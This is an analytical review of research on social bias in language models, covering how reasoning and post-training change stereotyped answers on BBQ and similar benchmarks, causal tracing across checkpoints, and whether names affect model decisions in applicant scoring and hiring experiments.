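Developers now train many models to reason at length before they answer. On BBQ's open questions, reasoning often makes a model more likely to answer "unknown", but it does not seem to make the remaining answers less stereotyped.

The standard BBQ score for such questions can conceal this, because it multiplies two quantities:

score = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × stereotyped answers / answers naming a person − 1)

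The standard bias score combines how often the model names someone when it should say "unknown" with how strongly those answers favor the stereotype. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Turning reasoning on raised accuracy from 26.1% to 84.3% and halved the bias score from 13.1 to 6.6. If the study used the standard formula, the gain in accuracy alone would have lowered the score further, but the stereotyped share of answers that named a person rose from about 59% to about 71%. These shares are rough estimates from averages over nine categories.

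When OpenAI's o1 named someone, it favored the stereotyped person even more often. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports that o1 chose the non-stereotyped person in only 18% of such cases, compared with 37% for the earlier o1-preview.

One explanation is that reasoning removes low-confidence guesses and leaves answers to the questions where the stereotype is strongest. In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) found a similar effect without reasoning, in models that return a probability for each option so that software can act on the top one. Their makers recommend acting only on confident answers. Applying a confidence threshold to one such model, IBM's granite-switch, cut the number of answers that named a person from 347 to 212 but raised the stereotyped share of those answers from 76% to 85%. The threshold therefore helped if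 the measure is the number of stereotyped answers, which fell by about a third, but not if it is their share of the remaining answers.

Havinga also shows that acting on a model's top answer can turn a modest stereotyped preference in its probabilities into a larger disparity in decisions. A model from Perplexity gave the stereotyped person an average probability of 65% relative to the other person, but when it named someone, it chose the stereotyped person 81% of the time.

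Reasoning can make models more or less cautious. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) prompted five models to think step by step about gender questions whose correct answer was always "unknown". Llama 3 8B gave that answer to 76% of BBQ questions, up from 43%. QwQ, a model trained for reasoning, gave it to 68% of questions in a test of socioeconomic stereotypes, down from 85%. Pearman and colleagues argue that reasoning is a superficial remedy because a small classifier could still predict from a model's internal activity whether it would choose a stereotyped answer. This is weak evidence, since a model's internal activity determines its answer whether or not the model is biased.

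Studies also report different results because they compare different things. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that enabling reasoning reduced social bias in some model families but left other word associations intact. It suggests that reasoning brings out values that developers emphasized in post-training. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found that reasoning models stereotyped more than their ordinary instruction-tuned counterparts. These findings are compatible because the second paper compared models with different training. Reasoning could reduce a given model's bias even if the training that taught it to reason weakened earlier safeguards.

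*Self-Debias* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a stereotype in a model's reasoning affects its answer. The researchers forced models to begin with a biased step, such as the claim that a male candidate is a better fit for chief executive because the job requires dominance. Accuracy fell in every model. In 12% to 33% of cases, the model then wrote something like "Wait" or "But", yet it usually went on to justify the stereotype. Because the researchers supplied the biased step, the test does not show how often models produce such steps on their own. In a separate run without a forced step, Qwen3-8B made 89 errors on 1,000 BBQ questions, and 29% of those errors involved reasoning that relied on a stereotype.

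When Feng, Zhao and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to review its answers for bias, its accuracy on BBQ fell from 95% to 91%, and its average score across eight fairness and general benchmarks fell from 77.5 to 64.0.

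## Stereotypes tracked from pretraining through post-training

Most of the models in the prompting experiments had already been through post-training, so the experiments cannot show when the models acquired their associations. Finding out requires checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes checkpoints of its OLMo models along with their training text. Yahia and colleagues scored more than 780 checkpoints from OLMo 2 and several other model families on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Stereotyped preferences appeared early in pretraining and changed little afterward. Other studies suggest that post-training mainly changes how often those preferences appear in a model's answers.

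### An early rise and a long plateau

The smallest OLMo 2 model, with 1 billion weights, was pretrained for about 1.9 million steps. Its stereotype scores rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps (6.82% of pretraining), which covered roughly 270 billion tokens. The overall scores then stayed nearly level through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training, though scores for some types of bias shifted slightly. Stereotype preferences also formed early in the 7-billion and 13-billion versions and in an older model, Pythia 1B.

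In a separate run with more frequent checkpoints, the model preferred the stereotype on 46% of CrowS-Pairs items before training, 54% after 5,000 steps and 58% after 20,000.

A score of 50% is not always neutral. On religion, the untrained model preferred the stereotype in only 21% of pairs, although a model with random weights cannot have learned anything about religions. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, including the words that name the group, so the score probably also reflects factors such as the number of tokens in a group's name. After 20,000 steps, the religion score had risen to 41%. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that the model was biased against the stereotypes, even though training had moved it toward them.

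The scores rose at about the same time as the model's general language ability. Across checkpoints, the two had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.96. This is weak evidence of a connection, because any two quantities that rise early and then level off will be correlated.

### Word co-occurrence as the origin

A model's preferences correlate with word co-occurrence in its training text, which is better evidence of where the preferences come from. Yahia and colleagues counted two words as co-occurring when they were within 40 words of each other. The correlation held steady through post-training and appeared for most types of bias.

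Counts of this kind ignore meaning, so a sentence denying that Italians are lazy adds to the count just as one asserting it does. Proving that co-occurrence causes the preference would require changing the text and retraining the model, which takes a lot of compute for large models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes very small models as a substitute, reducing a pretraining run from over 500 GPU-hours to under 30, and uses them to study how gender imbalance and toxicity in the text influence bias. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) added bias to training data and found that models amplified some types, such as bias about sexual orientation, more than others, so a model's associations need not be proportional to those in its text.

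In *How Far Can Bias Go?* (2024; conference version 2026), Thaler, Köksal and colleagues compared the first OLMo model's pretraining text with its output. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents from the pretraining corpus and counted gendered words in the sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. They then had the base model and two post-trained versions write more than 3 million responses in total about the same occupations. The base model's output followed the corpus closely but mentioned women slightly less often.

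The post-trained versions mentioned women more often but kept the stereotyped pattern across occupations. Part of the increase may come from the prompts, because Thaler and colleagues gave the base model unfinished sentences to complete but asked the post-trained versions questions. They also discarded texts that mentioned both genders or neither, so a model that learned to write "they" would not have looked any fairer.

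### Random seeds and data recipes

Two models trained on the same text can still differ, because the random seed determines their initial weights and the order of the training data. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of Pythia 410M that differed only in their seeds. The overall scores were similar, with standard deviations of 1.21 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet. But the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance ranged from 45.83% to 65.28%.

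That category has only 72 pairs, so the spread amounts to 14 pairs. If ten models chose at random on every pair, their highest and lowest scores would typically differ by about 18 points. The result is therefore a better reason to distrust scores for small categories than to conclude that the seed changes a model's bias about physical appearance. Choosing a favorable seed would not reliably reduce bias either, since the seed that scored closest to 50% on CrowS-Pairs was not the closest on StereoSet.

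The researchers also compared 25 models with 1 billion weights, each trained on a different mixture of text. Scores ranged from 52.0% to 59.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 59.4% to 63.7% on StereoSet. Removing Reddit posts from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks but moved the race scores in opposite directions. Many of these differences are too small to interpret, because each model's score has a margin of error of about two points and each mixture had only one training run.

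The largest difference came from strict filtering. A model trained on a general web corpus scored 59.2% on CrowS-Pairs, while one trained on the 3% of that corpus that a classifier rated most educational scored 52.0%. The same filtering lowered the StereoSet score by only two points. Filtering can evidently change CrowS-Pairs results, but it also changes the topics and style of the text, so it is unclear which change lowered the score.

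### Tracing a preference through the model

A stable score does not prove that the mechanism behind it is stable, since post-training could rearrange a model's internal activity and still leave the same preference. Yahia and colleagues examined this with *causal tracing*, which disrupts a model's processing of a sentence and then repairs one part at a time. They took sentences from StereoSet about gender, race and profession, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and its twin with "diligent", and processed each pair in three ways:

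1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences normally, and the researchers save its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the group word, "Italy", so that the model has less information about which group the sentence concerns.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put one saved activation back in its place, then repeat this for every token and layer.

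After each run, they measured the preference as the log probability of the stereotyped sentence minus that of its twin, adjusted for length and averaged over all pairs. The *normalized indirect effect* (NIE) is the share of the lost preference that one restored activation brings back:

NIE = (restored − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the preference is 0.20 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run, and restoring one activation raises it to 0.17. The effect is (0.17 − 0.05) / (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.8, so restoring that activation recovers 80% of the preference the noise removed.

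The table gives results for four models before post-training. The last column shows the effect of restoring the group word's activation in the first layer.

| Model and bias type | Clean preference | After noise | NIE at the group word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, gender | 0.241 | 0.145 | 0.70 |
| OLMo 2 1B, race | 0.130 | 0.060 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, gender | 0.250 | 0.135 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, race | 0.112 | 0.017 | 0.61 |
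| Llama 3.2 1B, gender | 0.236 | 0.133 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, race | 0.115 | 0.030 | 0.61 |
| Pythia 1B, gender | 0.180 | 0.128 | 0.64 |
| Pythia 1B, race | 0.111 | 0.048 | 0.45 |

The high effects in the last column are expected, because restoring the group word's activation just after the first layer undoes most of the damage from noise added to that word just before the layer.

The middle column shows that more than half of the gender preference survived the noise in all four models. Either the noise left some information about the group intact, or the models prefer many of the stereotyped sentences for reasons unrelated to the group, such as a more common adjective. In the second case, StereoSet scores overstate how strongly these models link groups with attributes.

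The models also differed in which components carried the information. Restoring the output of the early attention layers, which move information between tokens, recovered 78% of the lost gender preference in Qwen2.5 but only 1% in Llama 3.2. A method that debiases one model by editing particular components might therefore fail on another.

### Exchanging activations between base and post-trained models

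Yahia and colleagues then repeated the tracing on post-trained versions of OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2. The same places mattered as before. Post-training changed the size of the preference only modestly and did not consistently weaken the stereotypes. The profession preference rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and fell by 9% in Llama 3.2, while the race preference fell by 2% to 4% in all three models.

As a stricter test, they patched activations across models. They again added noise to the group word in the post-trained model, but restored the activation that the base model had produced for the same sentence. If post-training had changed how the model represents the group, the base model's activation should have worked less well than the post-trained model's own. At the group word in the first layer, the other model's activation worked about as well as the model's own, both from base to post-trained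 and in reverse. The differences in NIE were at most 0.024, and none were statistically significant.

The researchers conclude that post-training preserves the representations behind stereotypes. This is probably right for these models, but the test was very unlikely to show otherwise. They report that the median similarity between corresponding weight matrices before and after post-training was 0.987 for Llama 3.2, 0.995 for OLMo 2 and 0.99992 for Qwen2.5, where 1 means that the matrices point in the same direction. With weights this similar, first-layer activations for almost any word should be interchangeable between the two versions of each model. Repeating the test on sentences without stereotypes would show whether the result is specific to bias.

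Qwen2.5 is also an imperfect example of a model before post-training. Its developers used earlier post-trained models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it, as *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) points out.

The evidence from Yahia and colleagues does not support their conclusion that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, because they studied ordinary post-training, which aims mostly to make models helpful. When Arzaghi and colleagues trained finished models specifically to balance stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, the association between women and poverty nearly disappeared. Yahia and colleagues also traced stereotypes only in models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights, and no model in their study had more than 13 billion.

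### The same pattern across occupations

Larger models show a similar result on a different measure. Sivakumar and colleagues compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the pronoun sentences of WinoBias. Across occupations, the two versions' biases correlated above 0.98 for both Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B, although instruction tuning reduced the biases somewhat. As with their prompting results, much of the shared pattern matches US employment figures.

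Stories written by OLMo 3 7B show that the overall level can shift a great deal while the pattern persists. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked the model for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying the workers' gender, then used a classifier to identify the gender the model chose. They tested the base model and the model after each of three stages of post-training: fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

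Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model had made half of its artists women, the final model would make about 76% of them women, but an occupation that started at 5% would rise to only 14%. Carpenters and mechanics remained the least likely to be women. In most other occupations, the model made a larger share of the workers women than in the US workforce, and the gap widened with post-training.

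The three figures rise from stage to stage, but their confidence intervals overlap heavily, which weakens the evidence for a steady increase. The base model also received a different prompt, a first-person description to continue, which may account for some of the jump at the first stage.

Gadhia and colleagues looked for a source of the shift toward women in the 2.1 million examples used in that stage. Female words outnumbered male ones by only 7.7%, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men, so simple counts cannot explain the shift. The number of men and women was also a poor guide to what the model learned from the biographies that Llama wrote for its own fine-tuning.

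When the prompt did state the worker's gender, post-training created a new difference. The base model's stories about women were slightly more varied in content than its stories about men. Each stage of post-training made the stories about men more varied, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations, but the increase for women was only 0.27 after the first stage and not statistically significant after the later ones. The final model wrote more uniform stories about women than about men. An audit that measured only how often women appeared would have missed this difference.

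### Swapping the instruction data

All of these comparisons follow a model through the post-training its developers chose, so they cannot show whether different data would have led to a different result. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* by fine-tuning two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction dataset and on the other's, using LoRA and three random seeds per combination. If the instructions determine a model's biases, models fine-tuned on the same dataset should have similar biases, whereas if pretraining determines them, the similarity should be between models that started from the same pretrained model.

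The researchers scored the models on 32 cognitive biases. Stereotyping was one of them, but most were errors of judgment such as the framing effect, in which a "90% survival rate" sounds better than a "10% mortality rate". Models that shared a pretrained model had more similar bias scores than models that shared instruction data. On a measure of how well separated the groups are, where 1 is the maximum, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random grouping. The same ordering appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

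This evidence comes from an intervention, but 0.104 is still a low score, so the groups overlapped a lot. OLMo and T5 differ in design and size as well as pretraining text, and the experiment cannot separate their effects.

On a test of whether models accept valid arguments more often when the conclusion is believable, both base models scored close to zero. After their original instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most of the models tuned on the other model's instruction data kept the direction of bias associated with their pretrained model. Pretraining therefore seems to have determined the direction of the bias, even though an intrinsic probe of the base models would have detected almost none. If stereotypes can behave this way, a weak association before post-training would not guarantee a small disparity afterward.

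Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, may depend more on post-training. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* reports that post-training amplified the internal signal for sycophancy and similar biases three- to fivefold, though in only one line of models.

### Abstaining instead of choosing

Post-training has a clearer effect on whether a model answers at all. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) tested 30 models, including 12 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. It used BBQ, which offers "unknown" as an answer, and UnQover, which asks similarly open questions but offers only two people as answers.

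After instruction tuning, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B answered "unknown" on more than half of the BBQ questions where their base models had made an unjustified choice. On UnQover, where that option was missing, stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in smaller models. GPT-4o mini often abstained on BBQ but favored women on UnQover. Some heavily post-trained models refused to choose even on UnQover, so removing the "unknown" option does not always reveal a preference.

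Declining to answer a BBQ question is correct when the text doesn't give the answer. It is a problem when the text does, or when an application requires a choice, such as ranking job candidates.

Jeong and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly enforces abstention and leaves internal representations alone. To compare the representations, they measured how similarly the base and tuned models arrange the same inputs. All the averages they report for corresponding layers were above 0.94 out of 1. But this measure covers everything the models represent about the prompts, so a stereotype could change considerably without affecting the score much.

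Their bias scores suggest that abstention is not the whole explanation. The table shows the scores for four of the pairs. Positive scores indicate stereotyped answers, negative scores indicate anti-stereotyped ones, and the maximum is 100.

| Model | Open questions: base → tuned | Questions the text answers: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.6 → 1.4 | 31.4 → 4.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 7.0 → 0.5 | 14.3 → −1.5 |
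| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.0 → 15.7 | 17.7 → 31.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.9 → 5.8 | 2.7 → 8.6 |

Answering "unknown" automatically lowers the score on questions that the text doesn't answer. The score on questions that the text does answer excludes "unknown" responses, so they cannot explain why that score fell so much for Llama 3.1 8B. Most likely, the tuned model was better at using the evidence in the text.

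In the two smallest models, instruction tuning moved the scores further toward stereotypes. Llama 3.2 3B abstained more often, but its abstentions mostly replaced anti-stereotyped answers, so a higher proportion of its remaining answers were stereotyped. Counting abstentions alone would have suggested that this model had become fairer.

### From associations to tasks

Most of this research measures associations or answers to bias tests and does not connect them to harm in an applied task. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) come closer to an applied task in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*. They gave 16 models sentences to classify and swapped in the names of politicians, countries and companies, producing 1.9 billion data points. Each sentence contained enough evidence to determine the label. For example, if a country's funding claims collapse when its partners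 ask for proof, the model should label the country "not credible" whether it is Sweden or Algeria.

The names still changed the predictions. Both base and instruction-tuned models favored Western countries over the Global South and left-wing politicians over right-wing ones. Elbouanani and colleagues report that instruction tuning reduced the average size of the bias from 0.432 to 0.346 without changing its direction.

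The direction of the change is more certain than its size. The paper reports a reduction that was very small compared with the variation in the data (d = 0.086), and it gives the same two figures for the variation between languages, so one of the two results may be a copying error. The audit also did not separately probe the models for associations, so its results are consistent with transfer from pretraining but do not demonstrate it.

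*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* measures both internal associations and biased output. The study fine-tuned Mistral, Llama and Gemma models on harmful or harmless examples, blended the resulting models in different proportions, and measured how far the internal representation of each social group moved toward those of negative descriptions. These shifts correlated with changes in biased output in 15 of 18 settings. The strongest correlation was 0.84, and the results were less consistent with LoRA. The correlation does not show that the shifts caused the biased output, since the harmful examples could have changed each independently.

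Published checkpoints would allow a more direct test. Researchers could fine-tune each of the ten Pythia models that differ only in their seeds on the same task, then check whether those with stronger associations produce larger disparities. Because the models' overall scores are so similar, researchers would have to compare particular associations, using many more sentence pairs for each than CrowS-Pairs provides.

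## Surnames, social class and scored applications

Few studies measure both a post-trained model's associations and its behavior on an applied task. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* measured both in eight recent models, using Chilean surnames that signal social class. Most models strongly associated elite surnames with an elite education but scored applicants with elite and common surnames almost identically. Other experiments have found that names do affect decisions, usually in tasks that gave the model less evidence or no explicit rule for weighing it.

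### Forced answers, voluntary answers and decisions

Surnames in Santiago are associated with class because elite families tend to live in the same neighborhoods and marry one another. The study used ten elite, ten common and ten rare surnames. The rare ones serve as a control because elite surnames are often unusual too. Without them, a model that treated every unusual name as upper-class could seem to recognize the Chilean elite.

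Each model answered 1,032 prompts, for a total of 8,256 responses. The prompts tested three levels:

- **Association.** The model had to guess the prestige of a person's university and the type of their secondary school from the surname alone, by dividing 100 probability points among the options. The score is the average number of points it gave to high-status options.
- **Stated inference.** The model answered the same kind of question but could reply that a surname was not enough to go on.
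- **Decision.** The model scored fictional applicants for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each of 192 profiles contained four kinds of relevant evidence and appeared with an elite surname, a common surname and no name.

The table compares elite with common surnames, except in the stated inference column, which shows how often the model inferred a status from an elite surname. The decision effect is in standard deviations of the model's scores. The last column shows how closely the model's ranking of applicants matched the ranking implied by the scoring criteria, where 1 is a perfect match.

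| Model | Association (points) | Stated inference | Decision effect | Passed equivalence test | Match with criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 100% | 0.000 | Yes | 0.996 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | 100% | +0.002 | Yes | 0.988 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 41.8 | 75% | −0.002 | Yes | 0.980 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | 0% | −0.049 | No | 0.929 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.9 | 0% | +0.031 | Yes | 0.670 |
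| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 0% | −0.021 | Yes | 0.966 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | 5% | +0.095 | No | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 6.0 | 0% | −0.034 | No | 0.782 |

The association was statistically significant in every model except GPT-5.4 Nano. All eight models also gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than rare ones, so rarity alone does not explain the difference.

Four models never stated an inference when they could abstain. One of them, GPT-5.4 Mini, had shown an association of 40.8 points when forced to answer. An audit that allowed abstention would have missed this association, much as the "unknown" option in BBQ can hide the preferences of instruction-tuned models. Gemini's abstentions were also informative, because it inferred a status from every elite surname and from no others.

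### Testing for a negligible effect

A nonsignificant difference does not show that a model treats two groups equally, since a small or noisy study can miss a real effect. An *equivalence test* can show that any difference is negligible. The researcher decides in advance how large an effect would have to be to matter, which in this study was 0.10 standard deviations. If the data rule out both a true effect of +0.10 or more and one of −0.10 or less, the effect is negligible by that standard.

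Five models passed. GPT-5.4 Nano failed because its estimate was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to +0.12. GPT-5.4 Mini's interval, from about −0.15 to +0.04, included a disadvantage for elite surnames but excluded an advantage of 0.10. Since transfer predicts an advantage, this result is also evidence against transfer. Llama 4 Maverick was the only model with a nominally significant advantage for elite surnames, and its interval extended to about +0.19.

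An effect of 0.10 matters in a competitive selection. If scores follow a bell curve and the top 10% of applicants get a place, that advantage raises a group's success rate from 10% to nearly 12%. The largest estimated effect among the five models that passed, 0.031, would raise the rate by only about half a percentage point.

The study also tested whether models with stronger associations had larger decision effects. The correlation across the eight models was 0.201 (p = 0.633). That figure uses raw score points, which are not comparable between models because one standard deviation was about 1.5 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 28 for GPT-5.4 Mini. With the standardized effects in the table, the correlation is about −0.19.

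Both figures are weak evidence. With eight models, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. Most of the decision effects are also indistinguishable from zero, so the correlation largely compares the associations with noise. The results for Gemini and Claude are more informative because these two models had the strongest associations and almost no decision effect.

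A finer comparison paired each of the ten elite surnames with a common one and treated each pair in each model as a separate data point. The correlation was 0.065 (n = 80, p = 0.565). These data points are noisier because each rests on only about 19 profiles, assuming the profiles were split equally among the pairs.

### How much the scoring criteria decided

The main prompts specified how much weight to give each kind of evidence. Gemini's scores were on average within 1.4 points of the scores those weights implied. A surname can have almost no effect on the scores of a model that follows a formula this closely. The four models that followed the criteria most closely all passed the equivalence test. Qwen 3.7 Max also passed, although it followed them least closely, so following the criteria closely cannot explain every null result.

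One variant of the task removed the weights and asked for a holistic judgment. Another moved the name from the application to the file's metadata. Neither produced a significant difference between elite and common surnames after correction for multiple tests. The strongest sign of a difference came from Mistral Medium 3.5, which scored applicants with elite surnames about one point higher in the holistic task (p = 0.018 before correction, 0.143 after). These results are encouraging but weaker than the main one, because the published equivalence tests cover only the main condition. The holistic task also still supplied all four kinds of evidence.

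Comparing elite with common surnames can miss other effects of a name. Qwen 3.7 Max scored applicants lower with a surname than without one, by 2.7 points for elite surnames, 3.3 for common ones and 5.8 for rare ones. The study interprets this as a general sensitivity to names, since the drop appeared in all three groups.

An average can also hide erratic scoring. GPT-5.4 Nano's average difference between elite and common versions was only 1.3 points, but the width of its interval implies that the differences for individual profiles had a standard deviation of about 40 points. Much of that could be random variation between runs rather than an effect of the surnames. Repeat runs that could have measured this variation were planned but canceled after spending reached $7.10, over the preset limit of $6.75.

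A similar problem appears when models write about applicants. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, analyzed nearly one million résumé summaries and found that when the name changed, the facts stayed largely stable but the evaluative language varied more, mainly at the extremes. When a model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, the decisions were unstable in both directions rather than consistently worse for one group, a pattern that a test of average differences could easily miss.

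The Chilean result therefore applies most securely to models that score complete applications against stated criteria. The study did not run harder tests, such as withholding some of the evidence or making the model choose between two equally qualified applicants for one place. Other researchers have given models tasks in which a name could more easily affect the outcome.

### Choosing between two people

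Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, asked eight post-trained models to make choices with little or no relevant evidence. In one task, the model wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then assigned one to lead a workshop on weddings and the other to lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give management to Ben. Across all eight models, decisions were biased for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Yet when BBQ questions didn't give enough information to answer, GPT-4 had correctly chosen the option saying so 98% of the time.

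To measure associations, the researchers gave the model a list of words and had it write one of two group labels after each. An earlier version of the paper, *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024), gives the formula. For girls, boys and school subjects, it is

score = (share of the girls' subjects that are humanities) + (share of the boys' subjects that are sciences) − 1

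In one response, GPT-4 assigned seven subjects to "girl", five of them humanities, and seven to "boy", five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43, where 0 means no association and 1 means complete separation.

These scores predicted GPT-4's decisions. A one-point increase multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68, which would raise an even chance to about 73%. However, GPT-4 completed both tasks in a single prompt, with the association test first, so writing "Ben" next to a series of office words may have led it to choose Ben for the management workshop. The decisions also closely mirrored the content of the association test. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity limits how well the result applies to realistic decisions, though it avoids the mismatched measures that weakened earlier comparisons.

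GPT-4 was also less biased when it answered yes or no about one person at a time than when it chose between two people. For example, it nearly always agreed that a female student should study science. The second format forces the model to give each option to someone, so even a slight preference can determine the outcome.

A high score on the word test may just reflect ordinary social knowledge. Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*, gave the test to seven recent models. Straattaal is a Dutch street language that borrows words from Sranan, Moroccan languages and others. The models had to match Straattaal and standard Dutch words with names that did or did not suggest a migration background. Scores ranged from 0.05 for Qwen3-30B to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Higher scores mean a stronger link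 between Straattaal and names that suggest a migration background.

Forty Dutch speakers who took a version of the same test averaged 0.84, and in 100 of their 160 completed tests every answer fit the stereotype. Oldenhof and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the two categories and sorted the words deliberately. If so, the test does not measure an automatic or hidden attitude in people, and there is little reason to assume it does in models. The models' scores also correlated with their direct ratings of how strongly they linked Straattaal to migrants (0.58 when the word test did not name the categories), so both tasks may draw on the same knowledge.

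The Straattaal study did not test any decisions, so its scores are the same kind of evidence as the forced answers about Chilean surnames. Claude 4.5 Sonnet could associate Straattaal with the people who tend to speak it and still treat them fairly.

### Missing evidence and borderline candidates

*Obscured but Not Erased* shows how much the evidence in a text affects bias when the model and the stereotype stay the same. The study replaced the nationalities in BBQ questions with first names and tested six models. When the text did not give the answer, all six had a positive bias score, from 0.006 for GPT-4o to 0.091 for Claude Haiku. When the text gave the answer, no score was above 0.008.

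Names had less effect than stated nationalities, which produced scores of 0.035 for GPT-4o and 0.290 for Claude Haiku on open questions. GPT-4o still made 68% as many errors when names replaced nationalities, but those errors were much less stereotyped. Among its answers that named a person, the stereotyped share fell from about 84% to 58%. The models may not have recognized the nationality that a name was supposed to suggest, or they may have recognized it and relied on it less. The study cannot distinguish these explanations.

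In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) had five models write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of their application. The prompt gave the applicant's first name but did not say whether to accept or reject them, so the model had to decide. The 300 names came from six groups, defined by gender and by whether the names were typically white, Black or Hispanic.

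Overall, acceptance rates for the most and least successful groups differed by 1.6 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. The next table shows how this gap changed with the applicant's stated qualifications.

| Stated qualifications | Mistral-7B | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 2.1 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Highly qualified | 0.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Somewhat qualified | 9.9 | 3.6 | 5.9 |
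| Not qualified | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

Names affected decisions least when the applicant was clearly unqualified. Mistral accepted more than 98% of highly qualified applicants in every group and rejected almost all unqualified ones, so acceptance rates could differ little between groups. The gap was widest when the prompt described a borderline applicant or gave no qualifications.

The disadvantaged group changed as well. Among applicants described to Mistral as somewhat qualified, white men did best and white women did worst. When the prompt gave no qualifications, Black women did best and Hispanic men did worst. One stable association would not easily explain both patterns, and An and colleagues did not separately probe what the models associated with each group.

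Converting these gaps to standard deviations makes them easier to compare with the Chilean null result. If each decision comes from applying a cutoff to a normally distributed score, overall gaps of 1.6 to 3.8 points correspond to roughly 0.05 to 0.12 standard deviations. Most of them are smaller than the 0.10 treated as negligible in the Chilean study, so part of the disagreement is about how large an effect has to be to count.

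### Full résumés without a scoring formula

A name can still affect a model's decision when the model sees a full résumé, but often in the opposite direction from familiar stereotypes. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) had 14 models decide whether to invite applicants to a phone screen, using pairs of profiles that differed only in the name. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favored white names by 2.1 points and men by 1.9. Each of the 13 later models either showed no significant racial gap or favored Black names, by up to 3.0 points, and most of the 13 favored women.

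If a preference for white men had simply carried over from pretraining text, the later models should have shown it too. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training reversed the preference. This is plausible, but they tested no base models, and a single model is weak evidence about all models released in 2023.

The direction of the gender gap can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with male and female versions. Each model was assigned two roles, regular recruiter and senior hiring expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%.

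Some of that gap came from gendered descriptions the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When they tested four models with the same descriptions for both genders, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models for the regular role and in one for the senior role. A name can affect a salary estimate because a résumé does not state the correct salary. The models might also have been predicting the lower pay that women often receive, in which case an accurate association could lead to an unfair recommendation.

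Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found larger gaps in interview decisions. Their prompts always told the model not to discriminate, and in a simple setup this kept the gaps close to zero. When they added a real company's name, location and description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, favoring Black over white candidates and women over men. On the bell-curve scale, a 12-point gap is at least 0.3 standard deviations.

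The résumés had not changed, so missing evidence cannot explain these gaps. A strict cutoff may put more candidates near the borderline, where a name can change the decision. But company details alone produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in three leading models, and removing language about diversity from the company description made little difference.

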